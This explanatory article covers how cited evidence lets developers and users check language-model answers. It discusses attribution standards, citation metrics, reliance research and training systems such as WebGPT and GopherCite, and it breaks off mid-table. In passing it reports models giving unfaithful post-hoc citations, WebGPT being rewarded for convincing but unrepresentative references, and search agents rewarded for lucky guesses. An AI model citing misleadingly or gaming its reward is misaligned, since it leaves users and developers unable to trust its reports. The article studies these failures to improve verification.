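# Why attributable answers matter: how cited evidence helps developers and users check language models

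## What it means for an answer to be attributable

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots and AI search engines run on such models, and millions of people ask them factual questions. The answers read fluently whether they are right or wrong, so many systems now cite sources, usually as numbered links after a sentence. The argument for this is that cited evidence makes an answer easier for both developers and users to check and correct.

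Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 75% aimed to "cite" sources, 62% to "attribute" text to them and 13% to "quote" them, with some papers using more than one term. A citation is a pointer from all or part of an answer to a source, even if the source has nothing to do with the answer. A source supports a statement if someone who reads the source would agree that, according to it, the statement is true. A statement is attributable if an identified source fully supports it.

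### A worked example

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) includes the example question "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The answer is Daredevil, Jessica Jones, Luke Cage, Iron Fist, The Defenders, The Punisher, and it comes with a pointer to a Wikipedia paragraph. That paragraph lists Daredevil (2015–2018), Jessica Jones (2015–2019), Luke Cage (2016–2018) and Iron Fist (2017–2018), "culminating in" the miniseries The Defenders (2017), and then mentions a spin-off, The Punisher (2017–2019).

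Comparing the two takes a few seconds but still requires some judgement. The paragraph gives only years, so placing Daredevil before Jessica Jones, and The Punisher after The Defenders, relies on the order in which the paragraph mentions them. Most readers would probably accept that order as evidence, though a strict reader might not.

On the lenient reading, the answer has a citation, its source supports it, and it is true. If the model drew the list from that paragraph, the citation is also faithful, meaning it points to a source the model used to produce the statement. These properties usually occur together, but any one can be missing when the others are present.

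Suppose the model gives the same list but links to a page about the New York streets where the crews filmed. The answer is still true and has a citation, but the page contains no dates and supports nothing in the list. A reader would have to open the page to find this out.

Suppose a fan page mistakenly lists Iron Fist before Luke Cage, and the model copies the list and cites the page. The source fully supports the answer and the citation is faithful, but the answer is false.

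A model can also misread the right source. It might use the Wikipedia paragraph but mistake April 2016, when The Punisher was ordered, for its release date, and so put it third. The citation is faithful because the model did use the paragraph, but the paragraph does not support the answer.

The hardest failure to spot is an unfaithful citation that supports a true answer. The model produces the correct list from its training, then attaches the Wikipedia paragraph because the titles match. On the screen, this looks exactly like the original example. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a small open model and put the share of unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia.

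Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the model used the source and the source supports the statement. Separating use from support makes it possible to describe errors like the misplaced Punisher, where the model used the source but still got the answer wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters to a user. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single decision it matters less than whether the person can verify the answer. The Wikipedia paragraph, for example, supports the list of shows however the model produced it. Wallat and colleagues argue that when a reader cannot easily check the answer against the document, as with legal and medical texts, people need to know that the model really worked from it. Both positions seem right for their own cases. Faithfulness matters in both cases to a developer who wants to know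 where an error came from.

### The attribution standard

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduced the most widely adopted test of support, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). In the test's simplest form, a statement *s*, read at a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because the truth of some statements depends on the date. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only in late 2016.

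In practice, developers or researchers pay people, called raters, to judge a model's answers. Raters first ask whether they can understand everything the answer conveys, and then whether the source fully supports it. An answer passes only if they say yes to both.

The first question is needed because much of what a model writes depends on context. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in which a user asks how old Harrison was when it came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence by itself. Raters have to restate it, at least in their heads, as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". The list of Marvel shows needs the same treatment, since the titles only form a claim when combined with the question. Even then, "order" could mean the order of release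 or the order of events in the story. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from raters at this stage because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in the answer without noticing.

For the second question, raters may draw inferences but not add assumptions. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the answer that he was 25, although that number does not appear in it. An answer fails if its wording is misleading, or if it leaves out important context or changes even a small detail.

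Deciding whether a passage supports an answer still takes some judgement. For example, adding up the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy requires arithmetic and also the knowledge that those three films make up the trilogy. In another case, the question was about John Mayer and the passage mostly used only his surname. The raters accepted the match, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, did not. Across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 92% of their judgements about support, which is good enough for comparing systems but not for settling every answer.

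Both questions deliberately leave aside whether the answer is true. Raters can check whether the list of shows is attributable by reading one paragraph, whereas checking whether it is true would require them to search for evidence themselves and decide when they had enough. Bohnet and colleagues, who adopted the standard for their own evaluation, add that factuality is difficult to judge for all but the simplest claims, since many questions have several defensible answers.

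The drawback is that an answer repeating the fan page's wrong list still counts as attributable. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and leave the quality of sources to separate measures. Readers of an attributable answer therefore still have to decide whether to believe its source, but that is a smaller problem than judging an answer that comes with no source.

### Citation recall and citation precision

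Most answers contain several statements and several citations, so a single yes-or-no judgment of the whole answer is too coarse. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on the AIS test. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to.

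Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and count every sentence about the outside world, however obvious. They leave out the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Without this rule, a system would lose marks for combining sources.

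Here is an invented answer with four sentences and five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel and Netflix announced their deal in November 2013. | A gives the announcement and its date; B covers only filming locations | Yes | A |
| Daredevil and Jessica Jones both began in 2015. | C dates only Daredevil; D dates only Jessica Jones | Yes, from C and D together | C, D |
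| The Defenders came out in 2017 and drew the largest audience of all the series. | E gives the year but no audience figures | No | None |
| The Punisher ended in 2019. | No citation | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

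The last sentence is true but still lowers recall, because the reader has nothing to check it against. The sentence about The Defenders shows a drawback of working sentence by sentence. Its citation supports the claim about the year but not the one about the audience, and the reader has to work out which claim is supported. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting users highlight a few words of an answer and see the exact source text that supports them.

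Either number can be misleading without the other. If the developer deletes citations B and E, precision rises to 100%, but recall stays at 50% because half the answer still lacks support. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

The details of scoring vary too. TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a track for systems that answer from retrieved documents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes checking each sentence of an answer against the document it cites. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) gives the previous year's weights as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. On that scale the sentence about The Defenders earns half a point towards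 recall. Deleting citation E would then do more harm than good, because a sentence that loses its last citation scores zero, as *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) notes in planning an entry for this year's track. Scores from different evaluations are therefore not directly comparable, even when the measures have the same name.

### Two ways to produce a citation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first looks for documents and then answers from them. In the version Bohnet and colleagues describe, a search component uses only the question to fetch passages that look relevant. A model then reads some of them, writes an answer and picks one passage to support it.

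Alternatively, the model first writes an answer from what it learned in training. The system then combines the question and answer into a search query and looks for a passage that fits. Bohnet and colleagues' version takes the highest-scoring passage that contains the words of the answer. This can produce unsupported citations, because a passage can contain those words without supporting the claim.

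Retrieving first is much more common than answering first. Of the approaches in Schreieder and colleagues' survey that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve first and 18% answer first. Most of the rest work from documents the user supplies, and a few search while they write.

A citation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that this is impossible when a system finds its source only after the answer exists. Retrieving first makes a faithful citation possible but does not guarantee one, since the model may still answer from its training even when given the documents.

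A system that retrieves documents and drafts an answer from them can add citation markers as it writes or afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found that adding markers afterwards generally gave higher recall, while adding them during writing favoured precision. (Recall here is the share of a reference list of citations that a system finds, which is not the measure defined above.) *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another method, in which software traces a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model, such as patterns of attention.

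### Relying on an answer

Whether citations help people depends on what those people do, which can involve trust, verification and error detection. For example, the faulty list with The Punisher in third place is followed by a link to Wikipedia. A reader may trust the list more because of the link. A reader who opens the link or searches elsewhere is verifying the list. A reader who recognises that the list is wrong, perhaps on seeing that the paragraph dates The Punisher to 2017, has detected the error. Verification and error detection can happen separately, since a reader can open the link and skim past the date, and a fan of the shows can spot the mistake without opening anything.

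Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling. People may rely on a system they do not much trust, for instance to save time. The opposite failure, underreliance, includes rejecting an answer that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Experimenters can measure it by giving people both right and wrong answers, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and counting how often people's final answers agree with the model's in each case. A feature that raises agreement with right and wrong answers alike has not made people better at telling them apart.

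Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the system on the one occasion it errs, that counts as overreliance under the outcome-based definition, even though deferring was clearly sensible. They would instead call reliance appropriate when people defer to whichever party they should expect to do better. This is fairer to the individual, but the outcome-based definition is more practical for experiments on citations, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong and wants to learn whether sources help people notice.

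*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that such a count cannot separate people who relied on an answer after thinking about it from people who just went along with it. Kim and colleagues also recorded whether participants clicked a source and how long they spent on each question, which partly distinguishes the two groups.

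## Why evidence should make an answer easier to check, and when it would not

Metzler, Tay and colleagues made the case for cited answers in *Rethinking Search* (2021), before ChatGPT was released. They pointed out that a search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the user to work out the answer, whereas a language model writes an answer but cannot identify the documents behind it. A model learns statements such as "the sky is blue" from its training text without learning which documents contain them.

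Metzler and colleagues, who worked at Google, give the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant pages with short extracts. A language model returns a fluent answer, but the reader can't tell how authoritative or complete it is. They wanted a system that would write the answer and link each assertion to a source, as a good Wikipedia article does.

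Rashkin and colleagues later argued that such evidence would help both designers and users see more easily how well a statement is supported. Bohnet and colleagues added that a reader who can see the source can also judge how trustworthy it is and notice nuance the answer leaves out.

For a citation to lead to a corrected answer, five things have to happen:

1. The source bears on the claim.
2. Reading the source costs less than searching afresh.
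3. Somebody reads it.
4. That person can see that the source and the answer do not match.
5. Noticing the mismatch leads to a correction.

If any of these fails, the citation corrects nothing, though it may still change how much people trust the answer.

### Whether the source bears on the claim

Systems often cite sources that do not support what they write. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources they cited. Metzler and colleagues foresaw this risk in systems that write first and add citations afterwards.

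Software can prevent a model from inventing quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that gives each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software only lets the model quote text that appears word for word in the document. This doesn't ensure that the quotation supports the answer, which depends on meaning, so Menick and colleagues relied on human raters to judge that.

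Even a fully supported answer may not be useful. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. Its quotation contained the same claim, so the raters marked the answer as supported, but they also marked it as an implausible reply because it did not explain why.

### Whether checking is cheaper than searching

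Fok and Weld use a maze to explain how evidence can make an answer easier to check. Suppose an AI system tells someone that a maze has a way out. To check that answer, the person has to solve the maze. If the system also draws a route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. For many problems in computer science, a proposed solution is quick to check even though finding one may take enormous effort.

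A quotation can make the answer to a factual question easy to check. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, a user can check the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighted text is much less useful for deciding whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer begins by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so anyone who reads only the praise will wrongly conclude that the review is positive.

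Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. It did in only five, including a set of trivia questions and another of questions about Wikipedia. Those five were also the only tasks where explanations clearly helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks.

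Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking them was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

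These results suggest that people check when it seems worth the effort. They are weaker evidence of how well people check sources, because a person can confirm a route through a maze by following it, whereas a web page can itself be wrong.

If the same reasoning applies to citations, they should matter most when a question is hard to research but the evidence is easy to read. A link adds little to an answer that one search would confirm. It also adds little if it leads to a 90-page report without giving a page number, since finding the passage could take as long as researching the question.

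Ordinary citation links can take a lot of work to check. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Attribution Gradients* that readers can learn almost nothing from a numbered link about what evidence the page contains. The page may also cite another work for the claim, so the reader has to find a second document. GopherCite's short quotations were an attempt to reduce this work.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) required its web-browsing model to cite what it found, because judging whether a source supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. The reader still needs to know enough to understand the source. For example, a link to a clinical trial is little help to someone who cannot read its results table.

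### Whether anyone reads the source

Most of the 1,000 American users surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said they check AI answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. The eight users interviewed for the paper thought sources were very important but complained about the effort of checking them.

People also choose which answers to check, and they may skip the ones that most need checking. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants overlooked the evidence when they felt confident that they understood the topic. A reader who shares an answer's misconception may therefore be among the least likely to open the cited source.

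In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) object to the kind of system Metzler and colleagues proposed. They argue that searching has value beyond finding an answer, because it gives people practice in verifying information and judging where it comes from. A system that hands over a finished answer takes away much of that practice. A cited answer is easier to check than one without sources, but it also makes the sources easier to skip than a list of search results does, since people have to look through the list to learn anything.

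### Which errors a check can expose

If someone opens the source cited for a wrong answer, what they can learn depends on whether the source contradicts the answer, doesn't address it, is itself wrong, or gives only one side.

A contradiction, as with the misplaced Punisher, is the easiest problem to catch, though the reader still has to compare the right details. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's errors of this general kind were mostly slips in paraphrasing or combining information, and that their paid raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

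If the quoted source doesn't contain the answer, the reader learns that the answer lacks support, but not that it is wrong. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered Saturday 17 March 1977. The verse it quoted describes closed shops, silent streets and New Zealand's defeat, but gives no date.

Some true statements will nearly always come with a source that neither supports nor contradicts them. One of Menick and colleagues' examples is "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations, which a short quotation is unlikely to contain. A reader who treats missing support as proof of error will reject some correct answers.

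If a source is wrong, comparing the answer with it will not reveal the error. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported by their quotations. When raters compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.2% to be both truthful and informative. For instance, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

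TruthfulQA is designed to elicit false answers from models, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday questions. But Menick and colleagues point out that having to quote something can itself push a system towards such answers. For example, if no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system has no quote to support the true answer.

Opening a bad source can still help if the reader recognises what it is. GopherCite answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and it quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. A reader who recognises the title will know to discard the answer. A wrong date in a usually reliable encyclopedia is harder to catch because the source gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

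One-sided evidence is even harder to catch. An answer about red wine might accurately cite a study that found a benefit but leave out several later studies that failed to replicate it. A reader who opens the link will see that the cited study supports the answer. To discover the problem, they would have to search for the missing studies themselves, though citations are meant to spare readers that work.

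Fok and Weld describe the same difficulty in a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A route to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but not how far away the other two are. To make the answer easy to verify, the system would have to draw the shortest route to each exit.

Kambhamettu and colleagues built a tool that does something similar for scientific questions by listing passages that contradict a claim beside those that support it. One user said that with the comparison system, "the onus was on me" to think of questions from the opposing side. The tool searches the documents that the answer cites and some of the works those documents cite, so it would still miss a study that is in neither group.

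Training can make one-sidedness worse. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewards WebGPT for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. They also saw signs that WebGPT accepted assumptions built into the question. A person who asks why red wine is good for the heart may get well-supported reasons without learning that the premise is disputed.

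As developers train models to cite only sources that fully support their answers, fewer answers contradict their sources or make claims the sources don't address. Fewer answers are wrong, but a larger share of the remaining errors come from bad or selective sources, where opening the link helps least. Users who repeatedly find that the citations support the answers may also reasonably decide to stop checking.

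### From noticing an error to correcting it

A source that contradicts an answer usually also gives the correct one. For example, the paragraph showing that an answer has The Punisher in the wrong place also shows where it belongs. If the source doesn't address the question or is obviously unreliable, the reader has to start again.

Fok and Weld use two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, to show how much a person's own accuracy can matter even when they can spot every AI error. Both sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them tell perfectly when it is right. When it is wrong, they do the task themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery is therefore right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases, and Blake in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. They detect errors equally well, but Blake more often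 replaces the AI's wrong answer with another wrong answer.

### How one checker can protect many readers

Citations could help catch errors even if most readers ignore them. Suppose 1,000 people read the same wrong answer, and each has a 1% chance of opening the source and, after opening it, a 60% chance of noticing the error. If the readers act independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^1000, or about 99.8%.

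A citation can then help that person convince everyone else. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, which found that one member can win over the others under four conditions:

- The group shares a language or set of rules for the problem.
- It has enough information to settle the question.
- Members who could not find the answer can recognise it when they see it.
- The person who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show them.

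When an answer cites a source, a reader who says the answer is wrong can point to a line that others can read for themselves, rather than offering only their word.

The correction also has to reach other readers. On Wikipedia, one editor can fix a sentence for everybody. A chatbot may write a new answer for each user, so an error that one user catches in a private conversation will keep misleading others unless that user reports it and the developer acts. Checks by paid raters help other users more dependably. Menick and colleagues used raters' judgements of quotations to train GopherCite, so each check could improve the answers later users received.

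Shared checking fails if everyone assumes someone else is doing it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes an academic review process that gives little formal attention to checking references, even though reviewers might seem the people most likely to do it. The reviewers it studied were becoming more suspicious of citations as AI-generated references spread.

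The 99.8% figure is also too high for some errors, because readers' chances of catching them are not independent. If the cited study is real but the answer omits other studies that matter, the thousandth reader is likely to miss the omission for the same reason as the first.

### Citations as a sign of credibility

The main objection is that citations also affect people who never open them. Metzler and colleagues listed as a benefit that references make it easier to highlight how authoritative an answer is. But to someone who does not follow the links, irrelevant references can make an answer look just as authoritative as good ones.

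Nakano and colleagues feared that people would rely too much on their own system, WebGPT. It made false statements less often than GPT-3, the model they built it on, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and people already tend to defer to automated advice. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a matter of monitoring less. They found that even random citations raised trust.

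If systems that cite sources are right more often, people who cannot check everything should trust them more. But a developer can weaken the link between citing and being right by adding citations without making the answers more accurate. The presence of citations also doesn't help readers identify a particular wrong answer, because it will have citations like the rest.

### When citations reduce accepted errors

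A simple condition brings the two effects together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works above. Take a wrong answer, and let

- *a* be the chance that a person accepts it without citations,
- *b* be the chance that a person accepts it if they see citations but do not check them,
- *c* be the share of people who check,
- *d* be the chance that a check exposes the error.

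If people who check and find nothing wrong accept the answer, the share of people who accept the error when it has citations is (1 − *c*)*b* + *c*(1 − *d*). Citations reduce accepted errors if this share is smaller than *a*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.70, *b* is 0.80 and *d* is 0.60. People who do not check then accept the error 80% of the time with citations, up from 70% without them, while people who check the citations accept it only 40% of the time.

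| Share who check (*c*) | Accept without checking | Check but accept | Total with citations | Total without citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Citations help if more than one person in four checks, and do harm if fewer do. The break-even point is (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *d* − 1), which is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

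That point depends on the other numbers. If citations were more persuasive and *b* rose to 0.90, 40% of people would have to check before citations reduced accepted errors. The value of *d* matters even more, and it depends on the kind of error. If *d* is below 0.30, as it might be for one-sided evidence, citations increase accepted errors even if everybody checks, because more than 70% of checkers still accept the error.

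The real values have to come from experiments. People who do not check may be more trusting to begin with, which would make *b* higher than *a* even if citations persuaded nobody. The assumption about failed checks is slightly pessimistic, since some people who find nothing wrong in the source will still reject the answer because of something else they know.

The condition also assumes that the answer is wrong, but a system that retrieves and cites sources may give fewer wrong answers. Suppose such a system is wrong on 10% of questions, and one without sources is wrong on 15%. If only one person in ten checks, people would accept 76% of the wrong answers from the system with sources, compared with 70% from the one without. They would still accept fewer wrong answers overall, on 0.10 × 0.76 = 7.6% of questions rather than 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%.

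## How developers use cited evidence to grade and train models

Developers who change a model need to know whether its answers have improved, and they may have thousands of answers to grade. Bohnet and colleagues describe two ways of grading answers that come without sources. Raters can search for evidence themselves, but this takes a lot of work and may not be feasible. Or developers can compile correct answers in advance and have software count how often the model's answers match them.

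Lists of accepted answers are easy to use but miss many valid ones. Bohnet and colleagues give examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. The list had only "Julie Deborah Kavner" for the voice of Marge Simpson, so the software rejected "Julie Kavner". It had 2016 for the last year Clemson University won the national football championship, although the team won again in 2018. For the origin of the tea in the Boston Tea Party, it included England and the East India Company but not China. In all three cases the system had cited a Wikipedia paragraph that supported its answer, so a rater could accept the answer after reading a few lines.

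### Grading an answer together with its source

Bohnet and colleagues designed an evaluation in which a system gives a short answer to a question and cites one paragraph from an October 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Five trained raters apply the attribution standard to the answer and the paragraph, and the answer passes if most call it attributable. The system's score is the share of 1,000 randomly chosen questions on which its answer passes.

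The researchers compared retrieve-first and answer-first systems with a third design, in which the language model writes an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page, and software then picks a paragraph from that page. The table shows the best system of each kind, plus an answer-first system that needed only 64 training examples. The last column gives scores from AutoAIS, a program that judges whether the cited paragraph supports the answer.

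| System | Answers matching the list | Attributable, according to raters | Attributable, according to AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves first | 41.1% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Answers first | 49.5% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Answers first, 64 examples | 39.5% | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| Model names the page | 50.1% | 46.0% | 41.5% |

The system with the most matches had the fewest attributable answers. Across the systems that raters graded, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. A developer who went by matches alone would have chosen a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) over a retrieve-first system whose model had 3 billion.

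Mistakes in the list explain some of the disagreement. The scores also measure different things, since a system can answer correctly but cite the wrong paragraph. Two versions of the retrieve-first system gave the same answers, 53.3% of which matched the list. One always cited the passage its search component ranked highest, and raters found 51.0% of its answers attributable. The other cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the words of the answer, and raters found 63.3% of its answers attributable.

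### Replacing raters with software

Having five people judge every answer is too expensive for everyday development. AutoAIS instead uses a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another. The model takes the cited paragraph, the question and the answer, and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The answer counts as supported if the score is at least 0.5.

AutoAIS ranked the four systems in the table in the same order as the raters did. Across the wider set of systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the raters' scores, but Bohnet and colleagues found much weaker agreement on individual answers. Agreement can be stronger for whole systems because errors in opposite directions cancel out over many answers. Bohnet and colleagues recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems but warn against drawing strong conclusions from its score for a single answer.

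AutoAIS also became less reliable as a grader when a system used it to choose citations. Bohnet and colleagues had it pick the best of 50 passages for each question, which raised the answer-first system's score with raters from 55.6% to 59.0%. But raters scored the chosen passages lower than AutoAIS predicted. The highest-scoring passage out of 50 may be one that AutoAIS overrated.

Longer answers are harder to judge. Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models*, compared AutoAIS with human labels on a set of more open-ended answers and found a correlation of only 0.36. This figure is for individual answers, so it does not contradict the 0.96 for whole systems. The lower figure matters for training because a training reward usually depends on each answer's score.

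Djeddal and colleagues also used AutoAIS to check answers from a small model that had retrieved two documents for each question. The retrieved documents supported about 79% of the sentences, but the documents cited for them supported only about 42%. The exact figures are uncertain because AutoAIS judgments agreed only weakly with human judgments on such answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model often retrieved a supporting document and failed to cite it.

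### Turning raters' judgements into a reward

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for answers that raters approve of. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems that learned from raters' judgements of cited evidence.

WebGPT wrote text commands to search the web, open pages and scroll through them. Another command copied passages into a list of references, and the model wrote its answer from those passages after browsing. Most of the training questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

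*WebGPT* describes how raters compared two answers to the same question without having to research it themselves. They judged how trustworthy the references were and how well each claim was supported, then said which answer was better overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons and used roughly 16,000 of them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives about 73%. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the overall verdicts, because adding the detailed judgements did not make its predictions significantly more accurate.

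A reward model can improve answers without further training of the main model. WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time.

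In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the 64-answer version's answers to ones that people had written using the same browser. WebGPT had first learned by imitating such people, so the result suggests that the raters' feedback improved its answers beyond what imitation had achieved. In another test, new raters preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. OpenAI had removed WebGPT's citations for that test, so the citations cannot explain the preference.

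GopherCite's raters had less to read, usually a short answer with its quotation. They judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation, and said which of two answers they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. Like the raters, the reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page.

Raters found 50.4% of GopherCite's answers to questions from Natural Questions plausible and supported when it wrote one answer to each question. The figure rose to 80% when it wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. Answers and paragraphs that human annotators had selected scored 83.5%. On ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations, GopherCite's best result was 67%.

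GopherCite also used the reward model's scores to determine when not to answer. If it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its remaining answers passed more than 90% of the time on Natural Questions and more than 80% of the time on ELI5.

Bohnet and colleagues object that the 80% figure is hard to interpret. Menick and colleagues started with 307 questions, but raters could skip questions, and the reported results cover only the 115 for which raters had judged an answer from every system in the comparison. This rule was meant to make the comparison fair, and it means that some of the 192 missing questions may have been dropped because of other systems' answers. But if raters tended to skip answers that were hard to judge, the remaining questions would be easier than average and 80% would be too high. With so few questions, the margin of error was also about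 six percentage points either way.

### Rewarding evidence in search agents

Newer systems called search agents may run dozens of searches before they answer. Developers often train them on difficult questions with short, known answers and reward them only when the final answer is right. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining the Evidence* that this method also rewards lucky guesses and shortcuts.

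For example, one of their training questions asks which organisation took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The chain of clues to the road begins with a charity that supports three health organisations, including a hospital in a city known for its stone buildings. An agent trained only on right answers correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. But it never identified the charity or the hospital, and in its reasoning it guessed that the city was Ottawa, when it was Kingston, Ontario.

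Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward agents for supporting each step with citations. Their method scores an answer's evidence as follows:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into simple statements, leaving a blank for each name the agent has to find. One such statement might be "[city] once served as a country's capital".
2. The agent searches the web and writes an answer with an explanation and citations. A second language model, the judge, checks which names the explanation supplies.
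3. The judge reads the text the agent found on the cited pages and decides whether it fully supports each completed statement.
4. Software discards supported statements that have no link to the final answer. A fact about Kingston, for example, counts only if other supported statements connect Kingston to the road and its new owner.
5. The evidence score is the number of remaining statements divided by the total number.

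The agent makes eight attempts at each question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its evidence. A right answer earns

0.7 + 0.3 × (its evidence score ÷ the highest evidence score among the eight attempts).

Suppose a question contains ten statements and the best-supported attempt has eight that count. A correct answer with all eight scores 1, and a correct answer with half as many scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

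Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 questions. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
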